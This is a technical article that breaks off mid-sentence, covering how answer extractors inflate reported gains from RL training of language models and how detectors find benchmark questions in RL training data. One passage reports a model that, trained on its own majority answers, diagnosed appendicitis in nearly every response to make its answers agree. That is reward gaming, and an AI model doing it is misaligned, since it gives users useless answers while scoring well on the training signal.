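A base model's score can be too low because of a bad prompt or because the extractor misses its answers. Testing other prompts requires new responses, but anyone who has saved the original responses can test the extractor by scoring them again:

1. Give the base model and the RL-trained model the same questions with the same prompt, and save every response in full.
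2. Score both sets of responses with the original extractor. The trained model's accuracy minus the base model's is the reported gain.
3. Score the same responses with a tolerant extractor, which accepts any explicitly stated answer and applies the same rules to both models.
4. Subtract the second gain from the first.

If $g_{\text{rep}}$ is the reported gain and $g_{\text{tol}}$ is the gain with the tolerant extractor, then

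$$\text{format gain} = g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{tol}} \qquad\qquad \text{format share} = \frac{g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{tol}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}$$

On the 500 ARC-Challenge questions, where Lyu saw a reported gain of 30.6 points shrink to 9.8, the format share is 20.8/30.6, or 68%.

These figures depend on what the tolerant extractor accepts. Lyu's extractor looks for an option letter in a box, after "the answer is", after "Answer:", alone on a line, or after "option" or "choice", in that order. It stops at the first kind of marker that appears anywhere in the response and takes the last letter marked that way. Lyu counts a response with no marked letter as wrong instead of excluding it, because a model's accuracy would rise if the extractor skipped the hard questions.

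### Five extractors on the same responses

Lyu also scored the ARC-Challenge responses with four extractors copied from public code:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain from RL (points) |
|---|---|---|
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | a box, then phrases and letters in the text | +1.0 |
| Lyu's tolerant extractor | any of the places listed above | +9.8 |
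| MATH evaluation code | the last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | the last box | +30.6 |

The loss with simple-evals is easy to explain. OpenAI's own prompt asks for an "Answer:" line, but Lyu's prompt asked for a box.

The 1.0-point figure from the Qwen2.5-Math extractor suggests that even 9.8 points is too high. Lyu's extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses, compared with 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct letter. Usually the model had written out the whole option on a line of its own, and in 27 cases it had left out the backslash that begins the box command. Counting these 43 answers raises the base model's accuracy from 78.4% to 87.0%.

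Lyu then had language models grade the responses to 80 of the questions. They marked both models correct 90.0% of the time, while the tolerant extractor put the trained model 7.5 points ahead on the same responses. So RL may have improved the answers very little here, and the true format share is probably well above 68%.

Small details of the code also affect the measured gain. The extractor in the Qwen2.5-Math repository has two steps, and the second searches the text for a letter if the first hasn't found one. Without the second step, the gain on these responses is 12.8 points instead of 1.0.

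### The main result

Lyu compared seven pairs of models using eight benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge. Each pair consisted of a public base model and a version that other researchers had trained from it by RLVR, with no SFT in between. The training problems were mostly mathematical, so developers often present a gain on a benchmark such as MMLU as a sign that the training carried over to other subjects.

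Each model answered up to 500 questions per benchmark with each of two prompts. One prompt asked for a single letter in a box. The other didn't specify a format, although the default system message of the Qwen2.5-Math models asks for a box. Each comparison in this study covers one pair of models on one benchmark, with one prompt and one extractor.

The main result covers multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. Lyu kept a comparison only if it met two conditions:

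- The reported gain was clearly positive, with a 95% interval that began at 2 points or more.
- The tolerant extractor found an answer in at least half of each model's responses, and the two rates differed by no more than 20 points.

This left 46 comparisons from four pairs, all with 7-billion-parameter models from the SimpleRL project. Three of these pairs start from Qwen models and account for 98.5% of the total reported gain, while the fourth starts from Mistral-7B. The three excluded pairs either showed no clear gain or had a base model that kept generating text until it hit the length limit.

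The reported gains averaged 22.5 points, but only 4.0 points with the tolerant extractor. Lyu calculated the overall format share by dividing the total format gain by the total reported gain, so that comparisons with tiny gains wouldn't dominate. The share was 82%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 87%.

This comes from how the models format their answers. Among responses in which the tolerant extractor found an answer, 26.6% of the base models' contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. The base models mostly stated their answers in a sentence. Responses cut off at the length limit don't explain the difference, which was even larger on questions where neither model reached the limit (34.7% against 81.9%).

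On MATH-500 and GSM8K, by contrast, both kinds of model boxed about 96% of their answers. Extractors that read only boxed answers showed almost no gain from formatting on either benchmark.

Because Lyu wrote the tolerant extractor, the study needed a check that didn't depend on it. Two Claude models read 2,720 responses without seeing the answer key or knowing which model had written each one, and a third settled their disagreements. When the extractor had found a letter, the readers chose the same one 98.6% of the time. They also found answers in many responses where it had found none, and these answers were more often correct when they came from the trained models. Using their readings lowers the format share from 82% to 77%, but the sample is too small to show whether the two figures differ. No person has read the responses.

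### Where the format share changes

The share stays high under most variations, but falls sharply under some:

| Condition | Format share |
|---|---|
| Main result | 82% |
| Only the prompt without a format request | 86% |
| Only the prompt that asks for a box | 79% |
| Model readers in place of the tolerant extractor | 77% |
| Every comparison with a non-zero reported gain | 75% |
| Only the Qwen2.5-Math extractor | 56% |
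| A different prompt, with one pair on MMLU | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO | 2.1% |

The 56% matters because the main result depends mostly on extractors that read only the last box, which account for 89% of the total reported gain. Lyu chose to apply these extractors to these benchmarks, but the repositories they come from don't. The format gain should be smaller with an extractor that also looks for letters in the text. The Qwen2.5-Math repository does use its extractor on MMLU questions, and the share was 38% in the one MMLU comparison that used this extractor and met both conditions.

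The 31% comes from a pilot with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo version. Its prompt replaced the default system message with another request for a boxed letter, and the responses could be only half as long as in the main study. The reported gain was 18.0 points, of which 12.4 remained with the tolerant extractor. Most of the 12.4 didn't come from better answers, though. The equation accuracy = $q \times u$ shows this:

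| | Responses with an answer ($q$) | Correct among those ($u$) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.8% | 55.8% | 30.6% |
| Trained model | 75.8% | 56.7% | 43.0% |

If $q$ had stayed at 54.8%, the rise in $u$ would have added only half a point. The trained model mainly became more likely to state any answer. That helps users, but it isn't evidence that the model knows more about the subjects in MMLU. The format share doesn't include this gain, because both extractors count a missing answer as wrong.

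The 32-billion-parameter pair is the strongest counter-evidence. Its share of 2.1% comes from nine comparisons and has a 95% interval of −18.5% to 19.9%. Before generating the responses, Lyu said that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. When the prompt asked for a box, the 32B base model used one in 99.2% of its responses, so RL had almost no formatting left to improve.

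Without that request, the low share is partly a coincidence. The base model boxed 1.1% of its answers and the DAPO model 14.8%. An extractor that reads only boxes gave gains of about 10 to 12 points from those few answers, and the tolerant extractor gave gains of about the same size from nearly all the responses. Subtracting one gain from the other therefore leaves little, even though they come from different sets of answers. This pair of models also differs from the others in both RL method and size, so it is unclear which explains the result.

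The 82% also isn't an estimate for any published result, because Lyu generated new responses and didn't reproduce the developers' own evaluations. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, the published scores and two of Lyu's readings are:

| Source of the scores | Base model | After RL | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo's developers | 38.0% | 56.6% | 18.6 |
| Lyu, tolerant extractor | 53.6% | 57.4% | 3.8 |
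| Lyu, box only | 24.0% | 55.8% | 31.8 |

The trained model's three scores differ by at most two points, while the base model's differ by almost 30. Estimates of the gain from RL therefore differ mainly because the base model's scores differ. But the developers used a different prompt, a higher temperature and much longer responses, so we can't tell from these rows how much of the published gain came from better answers and how much from better formatting.

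Format gains could affect many published results. Lyu examined 18 recent releases, which contained 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside the training domain. For 13 of these sets, the developers extracted the answers from generated text, where a format gain can occur. For one, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options, so they didn't need to extract an answer. They didn't describe their method for the other three.

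### How extractors go wrong

An extractor can miss a correct answer, or it can credit an answer that the model didn't commit to. Chang and colleagues call these missed credit and false credit. If $e^-$ and $e^+$ are the shares of all responses with each error, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = \text{true accuracy} + e^+ - e^-$$

The error in the measured gain is therefore the change in $e^+ - e^-$ between the two models. If an extractor misses correct answers in 20% of each model's responses, both scores are too low but the gain is right. If it misses them in 20% of the base model's responses and 2% of the trained model's, the measured gain is 18 points too high.

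Strict extractors mostly cause missed credit. Making them more lenient reduces that error but increases false credit. Suppose a model writes "Option B looks right at first, but" and then reaches its length limit. An extractor that accepts a letter after the word "option" credits B, although the model was about to reject it. In Lyu's study, the model readers disagreed with 3 of the 30 letters that the tolerant extractor took from after "option" or "choice".

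Taking the last number in a response is even riskier. If the correct answer is 72 and the response ends with "Natalia sold 72 clips, 24 of them in May", the extractor takes 24 and marks the response wrong. If a model calculates 72, writes that this may be wrong and reaches the length limit before writing another number, the extractor still credits it with answering 72.

A response can also contain two final answers, as in the 67 responses that had the correct answer in a box and a wrong one after the hash signs. A lenient extractor that searches the whole response may mark these correct, but software that follows the requested format would receive the wrong number. No extraction rule can establish which of the two is the model's real answer.

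Lenient extractors don't always favour the same model. In Lyu's pilot, an extractor with very loose patterns found answers in 10.0% of the base model's responses and 4.2% of the trained model's that didn't state any. On the main study's responses for the same pair and benchmark, it found an answer in 80.4% of the base model's responses and 99.8% of the trained model's. The measured gain was 14.2 points, compared with 3.8 under the stricter tolerant extractor, so the format share dropped from 88% to 55%.

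This difference in extraction rates was just within Lyu's 20-point limit. The difference for the ARC-Challenge responses was also within the limit, at 9.8 points, but it was as large as the gain that remained. Requiring similar extraction rates is sensible, but 20 points is a generous limit when the gain may be only a few points.

Some errors come from what an extractor does when it fails to find an answer. Open-Reasoner-Zero's extractor returns the entire response when it finds no boxed answer. Lyu's scoring program compared only the first character with the answer key, so a response that began with "Answer" counted as option A. About 7.0% of the base models' responses and 4.6% of the trained models' responses received credit this way, which made the reported gain slightly too small.

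RL can also make a model's answers harder to extract. In another pilot, Lyu tested Llama-3.1-8B and its SimpleRL-Zoo version on 100 questions. After training, the score fell 19 points with the tolerant extractor, did not change with the MATH extractor, and rose 5 points with Open-Reasoner-Zero's. The tolerant extractor found an answer in 80 of the base model's responses but only 53 of the trained model's. When it found one, the trained model was right slightly more often (75.5% against 73.8%). The apparent loss therefore came from a change in format, which shows that the format gain can be negative as well as positive.

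Mathematics has a similar problem. The measured gains on GSM8K and MATH-500 were about a quarter smaller with extractors that take the last number than with Lyu's extractor. An evaluator who used a last-number extractor would understate the improvement from RL.

The extraction rate, the share of the base model's responses in which the original extractor finds an answer, is a quick warning sign that anyone can measure before RL begins. In Lyu's main result, a higher extraction rate went with a smaller format share, although this pattern comes mostly from the Qwen2.5-Math extractor. Changing the extractor usually affected the extraction rate more than changing the base model did.

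### Checking reported baselines

Re-scoring requires the models' responses, which many developers don't release. When Chandak and colleagues disputed the starting scores in seven RL papers, they used only published numbers, from the models' official releases and an independent evaluation.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the paper on spurious rewards had 49.4%, while the independent evaluation had 64.3%, which is 14.9 points higher. Starting from the higher figure cuts the gain from random rewards from 21.4 points to 6.5. Chandak and colleagues list several possible causes of such differences:

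- the requested answer format and the way the extractor looks for it
- the sampling temperature
- the limit on response length
- worked examples in the prompt, which help an untrained model to follow the format

This check takes an afternoon and needs no computing, but it corrects only the untrained model's score. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* pointed out that a better evaluation might add 15 points to every model's score, trained or not, in which case the original gain would be correct. If it helped only the untrained model, much of the gain would disappear. You can't tell from published baselines which of these is true.

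The essayists agreed that both models should ideally go through the same evaluation, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models hadn't been released. They therefore asked developers to publish the models and the individual responses. The commenter eventually took the essay to show that the papers' evidence was insufficient. That is a fair reading, because this kind of check can establish that the evidence is insufficient but doesn't show that the methods failed.

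Some of the official scores come from prompts with worked examples, while the trained models had none. Chandak and colleagues concede that this comparison isn't entirely fair, but argue that a model with better reasoning should at least beat what a few examples achieve without training. The Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that the results held across several prompts. It also reports that the Latin placeholder text raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, which rather supports the complaint about the baseline.

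### Adapting every model to the task first

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, give every model some practice before testing it. If RL mainly made a model familiar with the type of task, its lead should shrink once the base model has practised too. The practice has two stages:

1. The model trains by RL on one problem with a known answer, which teaches it the form of the task.
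2. It then trains on the benchmark questions by Zuo and colleagues' test-time RL, with its own most common answer as the key.

Before this practice, models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an average lead of 27.07 points over it in published scores. After every model had practised, the lead almost disappeared. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern on MATH-500:

| | Published score | After practice |
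|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama-3.2-3B) | 0.6% | 40.5% |
| Version trained by RL | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Difference (points) | 49.4 | 5.75 |

Some leads disappeared, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the responses of a much stronger model, stayed ahead of the Qwen base model. The test can therefore detect at least some differences that a little practice doesn't remove.

The results are weaker evidence that the original gains were only a matter of format, because the practice changes the model's weights and may improve the base model's mathematics. If ordinary RLVR and this practice teach the same useful skill, the difference between the models will vanish even though the skill is real. It is fairer to conclude that the base model can catch up with very little supervision.

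The "before" and "after" scores also come from different evaluations. The original papers reported the "before" scores, while Wang and Heckel measured the "after" scores. The trained model's score drops by almost four points in the table, which may reflect this difference or some harm from the extra training. Scoring every model in the same set-up before and after the practice would have shown how much the practice contributed.

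Wang and Heckel checked whether the models had simply learned the test questions. They split MATH-500 in two, trained the models on one half and tested them on both. The scores on the two halves were almost the same, which makes overfitting to particular questions unlikely. This doesn't rule out contamination from pretraining, since the Qwen models' pretraining data may have included both halves.

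The method can also be used to compare unrelated models. Model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems with different answer formats, had a correlation of 0.58 before the practice and 0.91 after it. The rankings should agree if both benchmarks measure much the same ability, so the higher correlation is a good sign that the practice removes some irrelevant differences.

Evaluation with practice takes more computing than Lyu's re-scoring, which runs on an ordinary processor once the responses exist. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, evaluation took 19 minutes without practice and about two hours with it. Wang and Heckel note that majority voting doesn't suit programming tasks, where many different programs can be correct.

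The single labelled problem was essential in one experiment with medical cases. Without it, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to make its answers match by diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, and its accuracy was 25.0%.

### When a format gain is useful

Results on the same medical benchmark show why better formatting can matter in practice. The models had to name a diagnosis from a patient's history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports. Training raised Gemma-3-1B's score from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. MedGemma-3-4B went from 69.4% to 86%, and two Qwen3 models reached about the level of the doctors in an earlier study. Wang and Heckel attribute these gains to familiarity with the task format. Some of the improvement may be better diagnosis, since the models trained on the cases themselves, but in either case a hospital could use the trained model more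 easily.

In *Reachability Is Not Realization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a question realized if the model's usual procedure produces the correct answer, and reachable if a specified search finds that answer within a fixed budget. Suppose a company's software accepts only boxed answers, and the base model states the correct answer, B, in a sentence. The answer is reachable, but the software can't use it. RL that teaches the model to box its answers makes the product work better without adding any knowledge.

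Whether a format gain counts depends on the claim. If a developer claims that a model works reliably with a particular program, the strict score, which includes the format gain, is the right one. If the developer claims that training on mathematics improved the model's knowledge of law or biology, the score should exclude the format gain.

Even a useful format gain may not justify RL, because there are easier ways to get a readable answer. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) examines models that review and revise their own answers, and divides the change in accuracy into better content and better format. Format usually accounted for more of the change. In one test on GSM8K with a 4-billion-parameter model, having the model restate its answer without further reasoning recovered 63.5% of a set of answers, while two full rounds of revision recovered 19.2%. Full revision did better on MMLU and one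 other benchmark, so format wasn't the whole explanation there.

In the same study, restricting the output to a fixed grammar removed every unreadable answer. A developer who needs only a particular format can try this, or a clearer prompt, before using RL. Both methods also avoid a side effect of RL. In most of Chang and colleagues' runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the model learned to box its answers and kept doing so when the user asked for hash signs.

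## Detecting benchmark questions in a finished model's RL training

Rescoring saved responses shows how much of a gain comes from formatting, but some of the rest may come from benchmark questions that the model practised on during RL. If the developers haven't published their RL problems, an outsider can only use membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour or internals whether a given item was in its training data. The partial-prompt test is of little use for questions that appeared only in RL.

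Researchers usually rate a detector by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random training item above a random unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

### Why likelihood detectors need a text to score

Pretraining and SFT both lower the same quantity, the average loss on a given text $x_1, \dots, x_T$:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If the stored solution about Natalia's clips is in the SFT data, training makes each of its tokens more likely. An auditor can therefore check whether the finished model's loss on that solution, or its perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, is unusually low. A related detector, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, on the theory that a memorised text contains few very unlikely ones.

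RLVR doesn't train a model to imitate the question or a published solution, so neither is a useful text to check. The model's own responses can be checked instead, but the model assigns them high probability whether or not it was trained on the question. Liu and colleagues tested 13 variants of existing detectors, including some that scored the model's own responses, on models trained by RLVR and got AUCs between 0.50 and 0.65.

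### Sixty-four benchmark questions among 640 prompts

*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) compares GRPO with SFT in a small experiment. The researchers trained Qwen2-7B with GRPO on 64 leaked MATH-500 questions mixed with 576 other problems, and held back another 64 MATH-500 questions. The model could solve each of the 128 MATH-500 questions in some but not all of 32 attempts, so each could produce a training signal. After 20 steps, the model had seen each leaked question twice. The researchers also trained the model with SFT for one and two passes, then tried to identify the leaked questions from the loss on their reference solutions.

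| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.49 |
| SFT, one pass | 0.66 |
| SFT, two passes | 0.91 |
| RLVR, one pass | 0.49 |
| RLVR, two passes | 0.49 |

RLVR did act on the leaked questions, since 59 of the 64 had at least one update with a non-zero advantage. It also raised the loss on the reference solutions by 0.56, which means a typical token in them became about 43% less likely. But the loss rose equally for questions the model had never seen, so the loss couldn't be used to tell the two groups apart.

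The model's success rate separated leaked questions from unseen ones slightly. Before training, it solved the leaked questions in 14.1% of attempts and the unseen ones in 13.2%. Afterwards it solved 17.0% and 8.8%, so the gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 15.9. More than half of this growth came from the model getting worse at the unseen questions, which you wouldn't expect from practice alone. The interval only just excludes zero, so this is only a hint that RLVR leaves a trace in behaviour. Dai and colleagues didn't test any detector that looks for such a trace.

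### Self-Critique: asking for a different answer

Several groups have built detectors of that kind. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-Critique, a method based on the observation that RL narrows a model's answers. When a line of reasoning keeps earning rewards, the model settles on it. Self-Critique tests how hard it is to get the model to reason differently.

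It relies on entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$, then

$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

The entropy is zero when the model is sure of the next token and high when many tokens are about equally likely. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the question and let the model answer, always taking the most likely token. Record the entropy at every step as a sequence $E_1$.
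2. Show the model the question again together with its first answer, and ask for a solution that follows a different path. Record the entropies of this second answer as $E_2$.
3. Add zeros to the end of the shorter sequence until both have the same length.
4. Compute the similarity of the two sequences. A high value counts as a sign of contamination.

The formula multiplies the cosine similarity by the ratio of the two lengths:

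$$\text{score} = \cos(E_1, E_2) \times \frac{\min(|E_1|, |E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|, |E_2|)}$$

Suppose the first answer has four tokens with entropies 0, 1.2, 0 and 0.5, and the second has five with entropies 0, 1.0, 0, 0.6 and 0.3. In both answers, entropy is highest at the second and fourth tokens, so the cosine is high, at 0.96. Multiplying it by the length ratio of 4/5 gives a score of 0.77. If the second answer had nonzero entropy only where the first had none, the score would be 0.

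The formula compares the sequences position by position, so one extra word at the start of the second answer would shift every later peak, even if the reasoning were identical. Still, the wording of the request made little difference, with six versions giving AUCs from 0.70 to 0.76 on AIME 2025. But when Tao and colleagues asked for an unusual solution without showing the model its first answer, the detector did little better than guessing.

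An auditor needs token probabilities for this, but not the model's weights. The probabilities of the three most likely tokens at each step work nearly as well as those of the top fifty, with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.72 on AIME 2025.

To test the method, Tao and colleagues created RL-MIA, a set of deliberately contaminated training runs. They put 15 of the 30 questions from AIME 2024, and 15 from AIME 2025, into a set of about 46,000 RL problems, with two copies of each. They also built two smaller training sets, one of 950 puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, and one of 450 logic problems of a type called SAT. To each they added 50 more puzzles of the same kind, with three copies of each, and they kept another 50 unseen. The puzzles are computer-generated, so no model could have met them in pretraining. These are the AUCs:

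| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Knights and knaves | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| SAT | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Reported average | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Perplexity and the other likelihood detectors averaged between 0.42 and 0.59. The seen and unseen questions come from the same exam or generator, so a difference in subject or style can't easily explain the result.

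### DIBA: comparing the model with its earlier self

Liu and colleagues' method, DIBA (Divergence-in-Behavior Auditing), uses much more information. The auditor needs the model from before RL as well as the finished one, token probabilities from both, and a verifier for the answers. The auditor also needs some questions already known to have been in or out of such training, in order to fit the detector. The procedure is as follows:

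1. Sample eight responses to the question from each model.
2. Let the verifier compute each model's success rate.
3. Measure how far the finished model has moved from the earlier one on its own responses.
4. Feed these measurements to a small statistical model, which has learned from the labelled questions how to combine them into one score.

For the third step, let $r$ be a token's probability under the earlier model divided by its probability under the finished one. DIBA averages

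$$r - \log r - 1$$

over all tokens. This is zero if the probability hasn't changed. If it has doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, $r$ is 0.5 and the result is 0.19. Two further measurements record how much more likely the whole response has become, one of them adjusted for repetitive text.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on some questions from the MATH test set and used others from the same set as unseen questions. The AUCs were 0.71 and 0.75 for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models trained with GRPO, and 0.84 and 0.82 for those trained with DAPO. The finished model's success rate contributed most to the AUC.

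These are among the best results for RLVR data, but the conditions were favourable. A full training run made 60 passes over the problems, whereas the model in Dai and colleagues' experiment encountered them only twice. Early in training, when the model did about equally well on seen and unseen questions, DIBA performed close to chance.

The detector was also fitted on questions from the same source as those it was tested on. An outside auditor would normally have to train a separate model on public problems, fit the detector to that model, and hope it also works on the model being audited. The detector transferred fairly well between the two model sizes but much less reliably between GRPO and DAPO, and an outsider may not know which of these the developers used. Without access to token probabilities, the signal was weak, particularly for GRPO.

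Liu and colleagues also tested DIBA with a limit of one wrongly flagged question per thousand unseen questions. It found between 7% and 15% of the seen questions, while existing detectors found at most 2%. The evaluation had 508 questions, so that limit allowed no false alarms, and these percentages depend on the few unseen questions that scored most like seen ones.

### LaRA: looking at every layer

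In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) examine the model's internal activity instead of its output. They expect a memorised question to produce unusual activity when a key fact is missing. The auditor needs access to the activity at every layer, another model to write variants of the question, and some questions known to be clean.

1. The other model writes several questions similar to the original.
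2. It blanks out an important piece of information in each, such as the 48 friends in the problem about Natalia.
3. The auditor runs all the versions through the audited model and records the average activity at each layer.
4. Three measures compare the original question with its neighbours at each layer.
5. The auditor expresses each measure as a distance from the typical clean question, then averages over all measures and layers.

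One measure is the size of the change that the blank causes. If $S_0$ is the change for the original question, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for its neighbours, the measure is

$$\frac{S_0 - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If blanking out the fact moves the activity by 9 units for the original question, and by 6 on average for the neighbours with a standard deviation of 1.5, the result is (9 − 6) / 1.5 = 2. Another measure is whether the activity moves in the same direction as it does for the neighbours. The last measure is how much the activity varies when the blanked question is reworded, with low variation counting as a sign of memorisation.

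The researchers tested three public models, using 30 problems from each model's own RL data as the seen questions and the 30 problems of AIME 2026 as the unseen ones. They report these AUCs:

| Model | LaRA | Self-Critique | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| LIMR | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

The 0.80 for LIMR is hard to interpret because the two groups of questions differ in more than membership. One of the "seen" problems asks by what percentage $8.50 exceeds $5.50, unlike any AIME problem. Before this RL training, the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 6 of LIMR's 30 seen problems within five attempts and none of the AIME problems. A detector could therefore score well by telling easy questions from hard ones. The perplexity result also suggests this, since perplexity shouldn't reach 0.73 if RLVR leaves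 no trace in likelihood.

Gwak and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a second test. They trained Eurus and LIMR further on RL-MIA's logic puzzles and drew both groups from the same source. LaRA's AUC was 0.78 to 0.82 for LIMR and 0.62 to 0.72 for Eurus. This is better evidence than the main table, and it suggests that LaRA does detect something about training.

It is less clear what the method detects. The scoring rule assumes that activity for seen questions is more aligned with that of their neighbours and varies less under rewording. But in the paper's own layer-by-layer analysis of LIMR, seen questions were less aligned with their neighbours, and in the later layers they varied more. The paper doesn't reconcile this analysis with the assumption. It also reports the main result for Eurus as 0.63 in one table and 0.68 in another.

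### Questions the model could already solve

All these methods look for a change that RL made, but a problem that every rollout solves gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Liu and colleagues sorted their questions by the model's success before and after RL, and fitted a separate DIBA detector for each group:

| Success in the sampled responses | GRPO, 3B | GRPO, 7B | DAPO, 3B | DAPO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
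| Always, before and after | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Never, before or after | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| All other questions | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The detector did no better than chance on questions the model already solved every time. Questions the model never solved should also give no signal, but under GRPO they were somewhat easier to detect. Perhaps a few of the many rollouts during training succeeded, even though all eight in the audit failed.

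DIBA's blind spot, the questions a model had already mastered before RL, grows as models improve. It covered about 23% of the questions for the 3-billion-parameter model and about 38% for the 7-billion-parameter model. For a current model and a benchmark as easy as GSM8K, the share could be close to 100%. The blind spot matters less than its size suggests, because RL can't have raised the score much on questions that the model already got right. Exposure in pretraining may still have raised the score, but DIBA doesn't test for that.

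Easy questions also cause false alarms. Liu and colleagues found that most of the unseen questions DIBA wrongly flagged were ones the base model answered well and the finished model answered even better. Training on similar problems had improved the answers to these questions too, so they looked like training questions.

### Questions from pretraining

A model that memorised a question during pretraining may give much the same answer every time, whether or not the question also appeared in RL. A detector that treats such similar answers as evidence of RL training can therefore wrongly flag questions that appeared only in pretraining.

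Tao and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, which is widely believed to be in pretraining data. They put half of its test questions, four copies each, into the RL data of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and tried to tell the two halves apart. They then repeated the test on smaller and smaller selections of the questions that showed the weakest signs of pretraining exposure, as measured by perplexity. As a control, they drew random selections of the same size.

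| Share of questions kept | AUC, least exposed | AUC, random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.54 |

Self-Critique did only slightly better than guessing on the full benchmark but worked well on the least exposed tenth. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with their own detector in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*.

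Perplexity is an imperfect proxy for exposure, though. Questions with weak signs of exposure are probably also ones that such a small model hadn't mastered, and DIBA's results show that RL leaves the clearest trace on those. The experiment doesn't show how much of the rise from 0.59 to 0.88 comes from weaker exposure and how much from lack of mastery. Either way, an auditor who gets a low AUC on an old public benchmark can't conclude that the RL data was clean.

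### What happened when others tested Self-Critique

Self-Critique has had three independent tests. In the most thorough, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used the OLMo 2 models because their developers released all the training data. It matched texts seen in training with unseen texts in length and vocabulary, so that a program looking only at the words couldn't tell them apart.

| Tested by | Models | AUC of Self-Critique |
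|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | two 7B models, four sets of questions | 0.70 and 0.64 |
| Zhang and colleagues | eight models | 0.51 on average |
| Gwak and colleagues | three 7B models | 0.70, 0.44 and 0.42 |
| Shi and colleagues | OLMo 2, four sizes | 0.47 on average |

Zhang and colleagues' result is the most worrying, because four of their eight models were trained with the RL-MIA recipe. Their AUCs on the logic puzzles ranged from 0.43 to 0.54, compared with 0.63 to 0.67 for Tao and colleagues. They trained their own models, so the method may be sensitive to details of the training run. The average of 0.47 for OLMo 2 also includes data from a different kind of training, based on preferences between pairs of responses.

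Zhang and colleagues instead propose Min-kNN Distance, which requires only sampled responses. The auditor samples 32 responses to a question. For each response, the auditor finds the smallest share of its text that would have to change to turn it into another of the 32. The score is the average of the ten smallest values. A low score means the model keeps writing nearly the same thing.

The AUC averaged 0.70 over the eight models. For the four public models among them, the seen questions came from the RL data and the unseen ones from benchmarks such as AIME and BeyondAIME, so differences in difficulty may also have raised the AUCs. On the four RL-MIA models, where the comparison is fairer, the AUCs were 0.80, 0.68, 0.68 and 0.57. Rewording the training questions barely affected the result, so the method can help find paraphrases, but a positive result doesn't show which exact wording the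 model was trained on.

Their measurements also help explain why detection is hard. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the DAPO problems and counted three-word fragments of reasoning that recurred in at least half of the responses to a question. Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 for seen questions and from 840 to 3,476 for unseen ones. RL thus makes a model's answers more alike even on questions it wasn't trained on, and the extra effect on the training questions is small by comparison.

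A likelihood detector can give good evidence that a model trained on a question without showing that RL was responsible. On OLMo 2's RLVR data, Shi and colleagues found that the better detectors, most of them based on likelihood, averaged 0.90 for GSM8K problems and 0.74 for MATH problems. These results seem to contradict the case against likelihood, but OLMo 2 had also learned to imitate GSM8K text in mid-training, and the signal for those problems may well come from there. Shi and colleagues also found that purpose-built mathematics data was unusually easy to detect at whatever stage the model trained on it.

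They also measured the effect of a careless comparison by replacing the matched seen texts with random ones from the same source. This raised or lowered AUCs by as much as 0.42, and the direction is hard to predict. On a collection of mathematical web pages, it raised the AUC of perplexity by 0.29 and lowered that of a similar detector by 0.31.

### How uncertain an AUC of 0.70 is

Small test sets make all these numbers less precise than they look. With 15 seen and 15 unseen AIME questions there are 225 possible pairs, and an AUC of 0.70 means that the seen question has the higher score in about 158 of them. The pairs overlap, so they don't count as 225 separate observations. A common approximation for the standard error of an AUC $A$ with $m$ seen and $n$ unseen questions is

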